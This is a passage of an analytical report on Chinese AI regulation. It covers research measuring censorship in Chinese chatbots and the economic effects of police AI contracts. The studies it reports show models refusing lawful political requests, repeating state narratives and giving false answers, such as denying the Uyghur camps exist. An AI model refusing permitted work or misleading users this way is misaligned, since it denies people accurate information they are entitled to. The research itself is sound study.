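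Authorities removed nearly 1 million pieces of AI-generated content in one three-month span of 2025, and more than 6 million items in the first phase of the 2026 campaign, which lasted about as long. The two totals may not count the same things, so the increase could be smaller than sixfold. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also finds that enforcement intensified during the year, and attributes this to the labelling rules and to new rules for particular sectors. It puts economic growth at 4.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, below the 2023 rate. If the account of Beijing cycling between growth and control is right, technological confidence outweighed a sluggish economy this time.

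Yet some of the new pressure for control came from a sense of weakness. Chen's article, published in the CAC's own journal, listed six major risks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the first was a threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security, because hostile forces could use generative AI to fabricate political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports that the hacking ability of the top models was changing how Beijing saw the dangers.

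In 2023 a stronger American model had been an argument for looser rules, but three years later the minister cited stronger American models as a reason to tighten them. The cycle account cannot explain this reversal. Chen was not asking China to slow down, however. Rao (2026) reported the same week, in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, that Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown even as it issued these warnings.

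According to Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, the ministry's main political fear is networks that produce persuasive, human-sounding text at industrial scale. A chatbot that slips up in a private conversation is a smaller danger, which the Carnegie Endowment gives as the reason officials had relaxed slightly about language models. A chatbot's forbidden remark about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a viral post may reach millions. This difference helps explain why the CAC approved more chatbots than ever in the same year that it removed millions of AI-generated items from the internet.

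### The case for steady growth in control

Some Chinese legal scholars describe the same history without swings between growth and control. Zhang Linghan, in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), writes that China has relied on rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems instead of one overarching law, with regulators stepping in when a particular use of AI began to cause public concern. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, takes a similar view in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). Zhi says that because AI's uses and risks differ so much across industries, rules for each sector are more precise, and a general law can follow once officials have enough experience.

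Supporters of this view can argue that control has simply accumulated. The government added one set of rules after another, from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to companion apps in 2026, and did not withdraw the earlier ones when it wanted faster growth. Meanwhile, companies could tell more easily what would satisfy the regulator. In April 2023 they faced a demand that generated content be true, and within a year they had numerical pass marks. Zhang and Zhi were both writing for the state press, which tends to present policy as orderly, but the sequence of rules is documented.

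The evidence divides fairly clearly between the two readings. The crackdown of 2020 and 2021 fits the cycle much better, since the sudden halt to Ant's listing was not predictable. So does the July 2023 text, which softened earlier provisions on accuracy, fines and deadlines.

The political bans fit the view that Beijing's policy has been steady, because the 2023 revision kept and expanded them. The national standard that took effect in November 2025 also fits, since it was looser in places than the 2024 document it followed. If policy moved in cycles, the demands on companies should have been growing heavier by then, ten months after DeepSeek released R1. Approvals did not slow either.

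The labels, the higher fines in the Cybersecurity Law and the rules for companion apps fit both readings. The evidence from the 2026 campaign is mixed. The campaign's size suggests that the state felt free to press harder, and campaigns are less predictable than routine inspections. But many of its first targets were unfiled models and unlabeled content, which a company following the existing rules could have anticipated.

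Political control of AI output has only tightened, while other burdens on companies have risen and fallen. The idea that Beijing cycles between growth and control is therefore more useful for predicting those other burdens than for predicting political control.

The two readings may eventually diverge over a general AI law. The government announced in June 2023 that it would start work on one, and observers expected a first draft in late 2024, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published their own version that August, translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The government then postponed the law when it was most worried about falling behind.

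Beijing returned to the idea of a comprehensive AI law in 2026. In March the justice minister promised faster research on AI legislation. In May the State Council promised to speed up work on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI, but the legislature's plan, published the same day, scheduled a review only if circumstances allowed. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, repeated the promise of faster work on 3 November, but Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, noted that China still had no national AI law.

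Leaders dropped the law when they felt weak and took it up again when they felt stronger, which fits the cycle account, but the law's planned contents may not. Zhi wants the law to prioritize innovation and to settle who may use which data for training, because Zhi sees uncertainty over training data as the industry's biggest obstacle. Zhi also wants to move the filing and security assessment rules from ministry regulations into higher-ranking law. These changes would help companies with their data and make the content controls harder for a later government to relax.

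## How censored Chinese models are, and where the censorship sits

When people ask in Chinese about sensitive politics, chatbots from Chinese companies refuse to answer much more often than chatbots from elsewhere. In Alibaba's Qwen series, recent models refuse less often than older ones but repeat the government's account of events more often. Much of this censorship comes from training, so it stays in the weights when someone downloads a model and runs it abroad.

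### Refusals, false answers and omissions

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Because a model's answers can vary, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations, or fewer for Baidu's Ernie Bot. All the models dated from 2023 except DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they tested in early 2025.

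In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". Its labels matched those of human and AI raters more than 90 percent of the time, but it would miss a long answer that avoids the question.

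Chinese and American models differed less in how often they gave completely inaccurate answers, which Pan and Xu defined as answers that lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek's model failed this test about 22 percent of the time. Baichuan's model and ChatGLM failed about 8 percent of the time, within the 6 to 10 percent range of OpenAI's models.

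One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The answer alone doesn't show whether the developer trained the model to avoid the subject or the training data contained too little about Liu for the model to answer correctly.

Pan and Xu checked two other explanations for the refusals. One is that the models learn from censored Chinese text. If this were the whole cause, the refusals should largely disappear in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

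The other explanation is that Chinese developers had less money and computing power, or served customers with different tastes, and so built models that refuse more in general. To test this, the researchers looked separately at 30 of the questions that covered less sensitive topics people can look up on Baidu's censored search engine. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap with the American models narrowed.

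Both checks suggest that the companies restrict political answers on purpose. But Pan and Xu warn that their design cannot prove regulation is the cause, because they compared existing models that differ in many ways besides the law their developers must follow. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with regulation being the cause, but ChatGLM also came from a university, which may explain its openness equally well.

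An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The models refused 3.3 percent of the time overall, but DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models refused more often when asked about people born in China. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to describe Chinese figures but left more out of its descriptions.

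The researchers counted an omission when a model left out a crime, human rights record or similar fact that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned. This evidence is thin for Chinese figures, because in the English test on crimes the models reached 80 percent agreement on only 9 of the 57 people born in China. Most of the models were Western, so the facts they agreed on reflect Western views of what matters about a person.

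### What the models of 2026 refuse

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models. Four were Chinese models that companies offer as services: ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and a DeepSeek model. Four were American, and two were small open-weight models.

Their first test asked whether Chinese models are especially strict about politics or just strict. The researchers paired 58 political requests, such as for help with manipulating an election or censoring the press, with 58 non-political requests of similar severity, such as for help with hacking. They then calculated a difference in differences:

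(Chinese models' refusal rate on political requests − their rate on non-political ones) − (the same difference for American models)

The result was 18.4 percentage points, so the Chinese models were stricter about politics in particular. But the comparison covered only eight models, four from each country. Adding requests would make the measurements of those eight more precise but would not add any Chinese or American developers.

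The researchers tested whether chance could explain the result by relabelling the models in every possible way. Of the 70 ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese", 17 produced a gap at least as large as the real one (p = 0.243). Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini, the most permissive American models, changed the gap to −0.9 points. The comparison can show how these eight products differ, but the sample is too small to show that Chinese models as a group are especially strict about politics. The political requests are also a poor measure of censorship, since a developer anywhere might want its model to refuse to help rig an election.

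The second test is much stronger because it compares each model with itself. The researchers wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, which differed only in the cities and the government they named.

| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set abroad | Refused when set in a fictional place |
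|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The American models also refused more often when the setting was China, so some of the caution is not specific to Chinese companies.

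The Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests that involved organising other people and 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. When requests supported the government, the models still refused 54 percent of those that involved organising, but only 24 percent of those that only expressed support. King, Pan and Roberts had found a similar priority on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

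Chinese chatbots, however, are less selective than the social media censors. They refused 42 percent of requests for help with criticism that involved no organising. When the researchers asked the Chinese models to classify such requests instead of answering them, three of the four correctly labelled about 95 percent as non-mobilising. These models can therefore distinguish criticism from organising, but their developers have not trained them to act on the difference. This is probably because a company can lose its service over a forbidden answer, but risks little by refusing unnecessarily unless the question is in its own test bank.

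These figures come from requests in English. In Chinese, the gap between requests set in China and abroad shrank from 62 points to about 20, partly because the models deflected more, redirecting people to official channels or offering heavily qualified help. Deflections made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English.

On factual questions, by contrast, the models are censored more in Chinese. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, measured how often models' answers agreed with Communist Party talking points. Answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. An earlier CAISI evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Party narratives four times as often as American ones, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform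 Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

Chinese models also differ greatly in how much they censor. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank 2026) paired 32 English questions about sensitive Chinese subjects with matching questions about other countries. For example, it paired a question about Tiananmen with one about Kent State, the American university where soldiers shot student protesters in 1970. Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B censored the Chinese subjects 74 percentage points more often than the matching ones. The gap was only 9 points for Kimi K2, and a model from the Chinese company MiniMax showed none.

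An earlier run with only eight questions had measured Kimi K2's gap at 88 points. Any ranking of models based on a handful of questions is similarly suspect.

### Fewer refusals, more official framing

A model can be censored even if it rarely refuses to answer. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models that can interpret pictures, seven of them Chinese. They used 200 pictures, most of them politically sensitive, and also asked about some of the subjects by name, without a picture.

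An AI judge marked each answer for refusal and, separately, for "state-aligned framing", meaning that the answer advanced the government's account. Some answers described tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a military parade, or a detention facility as a vocational training centre. Four of the models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

| Model, oldest first | Refused | Used state-aligned framing |
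|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Refusals fell by about half while official framing rose nearly sevenfold. This is worse for users in one respect, because a fluent answer about a military parade does not show them that the model is withholding something, as a refusal would.

The exact rates are uncertain and probably higher than measured. Three human experts checked 200 answers, and the AI judge found fewer than half of the cases that most of the experts had flagged, though it was usually right when it flagged one. The experts also often disagreed about framing. The trend is more reliable because the same judge scored every generation, but part of it may come from answers getting longer. The typical answer grew from 203 characters to 806, which leaves more room for an official phrase.

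Frank's tests of Qwen's text models show the same trend, with smaller numbers. On 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen2.5 refused one, Qwen3 refused four and two versions of Qwen3.5 refused none. The average score for pro-Party slant, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 4.33 for Qwen2.5 to 4.83 for Qwen3 and 5 for Qwen3.5. Qwen2.5 was already close to the top of the scale, so the main change was that Qwen3.5 stopped refusing.

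The national standard gives companies a reason to move in this direction, because it limits how many permitted questions a model may refuse and does not penalise answers that repeat the official line. No one has shown that it caused the change, and not every developer makes the same choice. Human reviewers found propaganda in 94 percent of Qwen2.5's Chinese answers and in none from Z.ai's GLM-4, which answered accurately 88 percent of the time.

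Two smaller tests found official framing and false claims in other Chinese models. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from media tied to the Chinese state. The models repeated or failed to correct the claims 60 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports that when Estonian analysts asked DeepSeek's chatbot about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, it added a line about China's support for "peace and dialogue."

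The language of the question matters more for framing than for refusals. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Chinese models used official framing in 18.7 percent of answers in Chinese and 7.1 percent in English. The two Western models did so in 6.4 percent of answers in Chinese and 1.6 percent in English. A Western model answering in Chinese was about as likely to use official framing as a Chinese model answering in English. In Pan and Xu's results, refusals depended far more on who had built the model than on the language of the question. A plausible explanation is that refusals come mainly from what Chinese developers do to their models, while official framing comes partly from the Chinese text that developers everywhere train on.

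### The four places

Censorship can enter a chatbot at four points, from the text on the public internet to the app on a user's phone.

| Where | What happens there | Does it affect foreign models? | Does it stay in downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Censors delete posts, and state media supply much of what remains | Yes, if they train on Chinese text | Yes |
| Choice of training text | The developer leaves out websites and documents | No | Yes |
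| Further training | The developer trains the model to refuse or to give approved answers | No, though foreign developers train in refusals of their own | Yes, unless someone trains the model again |
| The application | A filter checks questions and answers as they appear | No | No |

### Public text that is already censored

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six linked studies. The researchers began by searching CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for passages matching news scripted by the Chinese state or articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Party app. More than 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, matched, which is about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

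Companies such as OpenAI do not publish their training text, so the researchers tested commercial models by giving them the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3 and 10 percent of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. This suggests that their training text included state media too.

The researchers then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta whose training data included almost no Chinese state media, and trained separate copies on state-scripted news, other state media and general Chinese web text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time. Other state media had a smaller effect, and general Chinese text had the smallest.

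This is the best causal evidence on any of the four places, because the researchers changed only the training text. It does not show how large the effect is in a commercial model, because Llama 2 was trained on the articles in one concentrated batch after its original training, while a commercial model's training data has them scattered among vast amounts of other text.

Western models give answers more favourable to the Chinese government when asked in Chinese, as the experiment would predict. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in English and Chinese, and human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75.3 percent of comparisons. For questions that did not concern China, the result was close to chance. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports a separate comparison that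 used an AI judge, in which the Chinese answer was more favourable 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models, American and Chinese, leaned more towards China in Mandarin.

State media also affect models in languages other than Chinese. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in a country's own language where the press was less free. The risk is probably greatest for languages with little other text online. State media make up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

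The Llama experiment also weakens one of Pan and Xu's checks. After training on Chinese articles, the model gave more favourable answers in other languages too, although the effect was largest in languages with similar writing systems. Censored Chinese training text could therefore affect a Chinese model's English answers, so refusals in English do not rule it out as a cause. The check on less sensitive questions avoids this problem, but it also cannot separate the developers' choices from gaps in the training text, because censors delete less on those subjects.

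### Text that developers leave out

The national standard requires companies to reject websites with too much forbidden material and to filter what they collect. According to an official report on the CAC's 2025 campaign, cited by Pan and Xu, Baichuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages. Outsiders can seldom measure the effect of this filtering because the large Chinese developers publish their weights but not their training text.

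The filtering is incomplete in at least one case. Frank found that GLM-Z1, an open-weight model from Z.ai, gave detailed and historically accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, the same model refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The model had learned the facts, so gaps in its training data cannot explain the refusals. A later stage of training must have taught it to decline in Chinese.

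### Training on approved answers

This further training probably accounts for most refusals by open-weight models. Noels and colleagues attribute error messages and identical stock replies to a filter outside the model, and refusals whose wording varies to training. Qwen's refusals mostly varied in wording. Some of them may not be censorship, since a model can also decline because it has no information about a person.

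Tests on downloaded models give more direct evidence of censorship in the weights. R1dacted, a 2025 study, found that DeepSeek's R1 still censored its answers when run on the researchers' own machines, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. Yang and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so all the official framing they measured was in the weights.

DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro gives favourable accounts of China in English too. *Model Audit*, a page on the companion site to the *Nature* study, quotes it describing China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", a Party slogan. The site ranks V4 Pro the most pro-China of the current models it compared, in both languages. Western models are also trained on Chinese state media but rank lower, so DeepSeek's own choices probably explain much of the difference.

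Other Chinese developers do less of this training. 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B refused none of Frank's political questions in English and about 6 percent in Chinese.

Western developers' training can also produce political refusals. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten commercial models, at least one of them from DeepSeek. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests to criticise the leaders of countries that restrict political speech, compared with 14 percent for leaders of freer countries. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer that criticised Donald Trump and refused every one that criticised Xi Jinping, in one case because such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China.

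It is less clear whether censorship carries over through distillation, in which a new model is trained on a Chinese model's answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the R1dacted researchers found R1's censorship in models distilled from it. But Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that CTGT, a San Francisco company, distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that it did not inherit the censorship. When asked about the camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model described "internment-type facilities".

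CTGT used 152 pairs of questions but studied only one pair of models, and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The answers used for training may matter most, since a new model is less likely to learn political behavior from answers that contain little politics.

### Filters in the application

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that some refusals come from outside the model. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions on Moonshot's own service, eight of them about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned distiller whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. The same model answered all 20 through another service, so the refusals must have come from Moonshot's service rather than the model's training.

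Liu and colleagues found a refusal rate of 86 percent for requests set in China, but they could not separate the effect of filters from that of training, because they tested the companies' services and counted a block by the service as a refusal. A downloaded copy of one of these models might refuse less. Still, some of the effect seems to be in the weights. The two small open-weight models in the study, one from Alibaba and one from Meta, together refused 37 percent of requests set in China and 22 percent of those set elsewhere.

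People in China may face more censorship than Pan and Xu's rates suggest. The researchers sent their questions through the companies' APIs and counted only how the models responded. When they tried some of the apps by hand, certain questions made Ernie Bot tell the user to change the subject, and the whole conversation then disappeared from the chat history.

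## How political control has helped China's AI firms

Political control of AI requires extra work from Chinese companies and makes their models somewhat less useful, but it also brings them customers and protects them from foreign rivals. Police forces buy AI software, and its suppliers may be able to improve it using the state's surveillance video. The government also blocks foreign websites, which leaves Chinese companies a huge market. Economists have shown fairly convincingly that police contracts helped facial recognition firms before 2021. There is much weaker evidence that political control has helped companies that sell chatbots and coding tools.

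### Police demand

Economists have usually expected autocracies to be bad at innovation, because rulers fear the changes that new technology brings and inventors fear that rulers will seize what they build. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI can be an exception if two conditions hold. AI must help rulers stay in control, which gives them a reason to buy it, and their purchases must lead firms to create more products, including some for ordinary customers. Unrest would then lead rulers to buy AI, which would strengthen both them and the firms, and the firms' new products would make further purchases worthwhile.

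The researchers tested both conditions for facial recognition with three sets of records:

- For unrest, they used GDELT, a database that software compiles from the world's news. It lists 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020.
- For purchases, they searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition. Police and other security bodies had signed 28,023 contracts with these firms.
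- For products, they used the official register in which Chinese firms must record new software. A program sorted the products by intended customer, and its labels were right about 72 percent of the time.

The unrest data are the least reliable of the three. The researchers argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and they found similar counts in Radio Free Asia's reporting. But King, Pan and Roberts found that social media censors targeted posts that could lead to collective action, so the news may miss many protests too.

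When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Because the average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter, the estimate describes the response to a serious outbreak of unrest and is of little use for predicting the response to a single protest.

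Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, jumped in the following quarter and then fell back, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. But something else, such as a local boom, could cause both unrest and purchases. To rule this out, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets but should not otherwise affect what software the police buy. They used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations of 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, that best predicted local unrest, given whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day.

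Police purchases also rose by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations after unrest predicted from the weather. That estimate depends partly on how the data are randomly split. Repeating the procedure with 100 different starting points gave a median of 0.24, so the effect is probably closer to the simple estimate of 0.20 than to 0.38.

The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This suggests they were using the software, not just buying it to impress their superiors.

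It is harder to tell whether the software reduces unrest, because the police buy more of it where unrest is common. The researchers therefore compared how prefectures responded to weather that tends to bring people out. Where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, the rise in unrest during such weather was about a quarter smaller. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, and neither did cameras without the software.

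This is the weakest part of the argument. In two of the four versions of the test, the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. The weather is random, but the stock of police software is not, and a prefecture that buys a lot of it may also have stricter officials or more informers. When tested, neither police hiring nor local leaders' chances of promotion explained the result.

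One study covered AI firms that won their first government contract from the police in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. These firms had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. Over the next two years, they released about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of the additional products were for commercial customers, such as shops.

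Winning any government contract in a place with unrest might bring useful connections, so the researchers also compared these firms with others whose first contract came from a non-police public body in a prefecture with as much unrest.

| Firms with a police contract after unrest, compared with | Extra products after two years | Of which commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Firms without a contract | 10.7 | 5.1 |
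| Firms with another kind of government contract | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| The same, adjusted for firm size and contract value | 4.0 (not significant) | 2.0 (not significant) |

Beraja and colleagues think the adjustment in the last row goes too far, since money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm. That is fair, but it means much of the benefit may come from the size of the contract and have little to do with policing. When they used unrest predicted from the weather, the adjusted gain was 1.6 commercial products, this time statistically significant. Police contracts therefore probably led to more commercial products, but the effect beyond the money may be only about a third of the headline figure.

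Firms with police contracts were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting. The researchers take this as a sign that the firms had reached the technological frontier. But the export data came largely from a list of AI surveillance deals with governments, so the result mainly shows that the firms could sell surveillance systems to other states.

The political motive seems to matter less than the contract itself. Police contracts increased firms' commercial software output at least as much in prefectures with unrest as in calm ones, so firms with politically urgent contracts did not neglect ordinary customers. The researchers compare the process to American military research, which led to the internet. A democratic government that bought as much facial recognition might help its firms in the same way, although it would probably face more opposition.

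Facial recognition firms that won no contracts did not produce less, so the winners do not seem to have grown at their expense. But the researchers studied only facial recognition and could not tell whether police spending drew engineers and investment away from other kinds of AI, such as language models. They also do not claim that repression is the main source of Chinese AI innovation.

Police work also hurt firms in ways the study did not measure. In October 2019 the US government put SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek on a trade blacklist for their part in surveillance of Uyghurs, which restricted their access to American technology. Local governments were not always good customers either. The legal scholars Cheng and Lim note in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* (2025) that SenseTime had reported losses every year since 2019. Its revenue fell 10.6 percent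 in 2023 because "smart city" projects brought in less and public customers had not paid their bills.

### Data from surveillance cameras

A police contract may give a firm data as well as money. Facial recognition software learns from many pictures of the same faces, taken from different angles and in different light. A private company can collect some of these, but police cameras film the same people every day. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) gives the example of a firm that trains a program on police video and then adapts it for a shop that wants to track customers.

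The same video can be used to develop both police and commercial software. Even if the firm has to give the video back, it can benefit commercially as long as it may reuse the trained program. But engineers working on a police project are not building products for shops, so whether commercial software increases or decreases overall has to be measured.

The researchers could not observe which video each firm received, so they classified contracts by the number of cameras per person. They called a contract "data-rich" if the prefecture had an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per person when it awarded the contract, and "data-scarce" otherwise. This measure is reasonable because it reflects how often the cameras record the same face.

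They then used a triple-differences design, comparing each firm's output before and after its first police contract, using firms that won contracts at other times to account for the industry's general growth, and comparing the increase after data-rich contracts with the increase after data-scarce ones. Because all these firms won police contracts, the design removes any benefits common to police contracts, such as prestige. The table gives the results after three years.

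| Software products | Increase after a data-scarce contract | Increase after a data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The researchers estimated the differences at 20.2 percent for commercial software and 51.9 percent for government software. By this measure, the extra data accounts for about a quarter of the increase in commercial products after a data-rich contract. The true share could be higher because data-scarce contracts also provide some video.

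The firms that won data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, so they might have grown faster anyway. But their output had not been growing faster before the contract, and adjusting for age, capital and earlier output barely changed the result. The researchers also adjusted for the value of the contract, the wealth of the prefecture and the tasks in the contract. The result changed little when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, left out firms working in their home province, or looked only at firms whose parent company already had a government contract and so had less to gain in reputation from another one.

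Cheng and Lim question whether the firms were allowed to use the data. They examined how the state deals with private AI companies as an investor, regulator and customer, and found it less controlling than outsiders often assume. The state usually holds minority stakes, for example, and local governments rely more on subsidies than on orders. As a customer, however, the state can be strict about data.

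Yitu supplied facial recognition to railway police in Nanjing under a contract that required it to hand over everything it had built specially for them, including the source code, return all the data, and keep no copies of either. Huawei had to accept similar terms when it provided cloud services to the Sichuan provincial government, with a penalty of 30 percent of the contract's value if it broke them. A manager at a state-owned company told the researchers that data from such projects stays in government databases.

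Cheng and Lim think that firms innovate after winning contracts because the state pays them to build products to demanding specifications. They add that firms have good reason to avoid government data, since misusing it is illegal and firms can instead use public data, their own data or artificially generated images.

This objection is serious, but it rests on a few contracts and interviews, and Cheng and Lim do not rule out informal sharing. In 2019 the founder of a leading Chinese AI firm said publicly that the government was the biggest source of data for companies like his. The economists also found that firms released more commercial software after working in places with more cameras, even after adjusting for money and specifications. Both sets of findings could be right if engineers learned from the video while working on police systems and kept the know-how after returning the data.

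### A protected home market

China's internet controls also keep out many foreign competitors. Google closed its censored Chinese search engine in 2010, which left Baidu without its strongest rival. Foreign companies can sometimes stay if they follow the rules, as Microsoft has with its search engine Bing. The protection is partly a by-product of censorship, because the rules do the most harm to companies that have to defend their reputation in freer countries.

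The idea that China's internet controls could be deliberate industrial policy is at least a decade old. *Can a closed internet be good industrial policy?* (Batson, 2015) responded to Chinese statements that had begun to defend the controls on economic grounds as well as the usual political and moral ones.

The claim that political control has helped China's AI firms is plausible but hard to test, since no one can observe a China with an open internet. The success of Baidu or WeChat is weak evidence, because Chinese companies might have beaten foreign ones anyway by understanding local customers better. Uber, for example, could operate freely in China but sold its Chinese business to Didi in 2016 after an expensive price war.

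The best available evidence comes from *Damocles's Switchboard*, a study of what happened when China sharply tightened its internet controls in 2014. Revenue at Chinese firms that relied heavily on data rose 26 percent relative to other Chinese firms. The explanation is that people who lose access to foreign services turn to Chinese ones, which then collect the data the foreign services would have received.

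This is better evidence than the success of any one company, but it has limits. The 26 percent gain is relative to other Chinese firms, some of which may have lost business because of the controls, so it doesn't measure the effect on the whole economy. Smartphones were also spreading quickly in China at the time, which would have helped the same data-heavy firms. Revenue can also grow without any improvement in technology, particularly in a market with fewer competitors.

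Protection can also create a problem for the state, because companies that have grown large using Chinese users' data may later expand abroad, where Beijing has less control over the data. After Didi listed in the United States in 2021, Chinese regulators investigated it, citing data security.

### Do chatbots and coding tools benefit too?

Facial recognition firms were unusually well placed to benefit from political control. Security bodies signed 81 percent of the public contracts in the two economic studies, and the video they collected was close to what the firms needed. Chatbot companies, by contrast, have hundreds of millions of ordinary users, sell to businesses and train mainly on text.

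The police are still buying AI, and the newer systems do more than match faces. Olcott (2026), in *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, reviewed more than a dozen procurement documents for the *Financial Times* and found local governments buying systems to track people, analyse their behaviour and predict unrest. The documents can show what officials want, but there are too few of them to show how much officials spend.

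Some of this money goes to companies that make language models. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that iFlytek was a major supplier of such systems to the police, courts and prisons. iFlytek, a speech technology company, has long sold to the state, and it is the language-model company most like the facial recognition firms in the earlier studies.

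Chinese government offices adopted DeepSeek's technology within about two months of R1's release, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. The military followed, specifying tools built on DeepSeek's models in dozens of procurement documents over six months in 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Reuters, whose report appeared in the Taipei Times (2025), could not verify all of these tenders.

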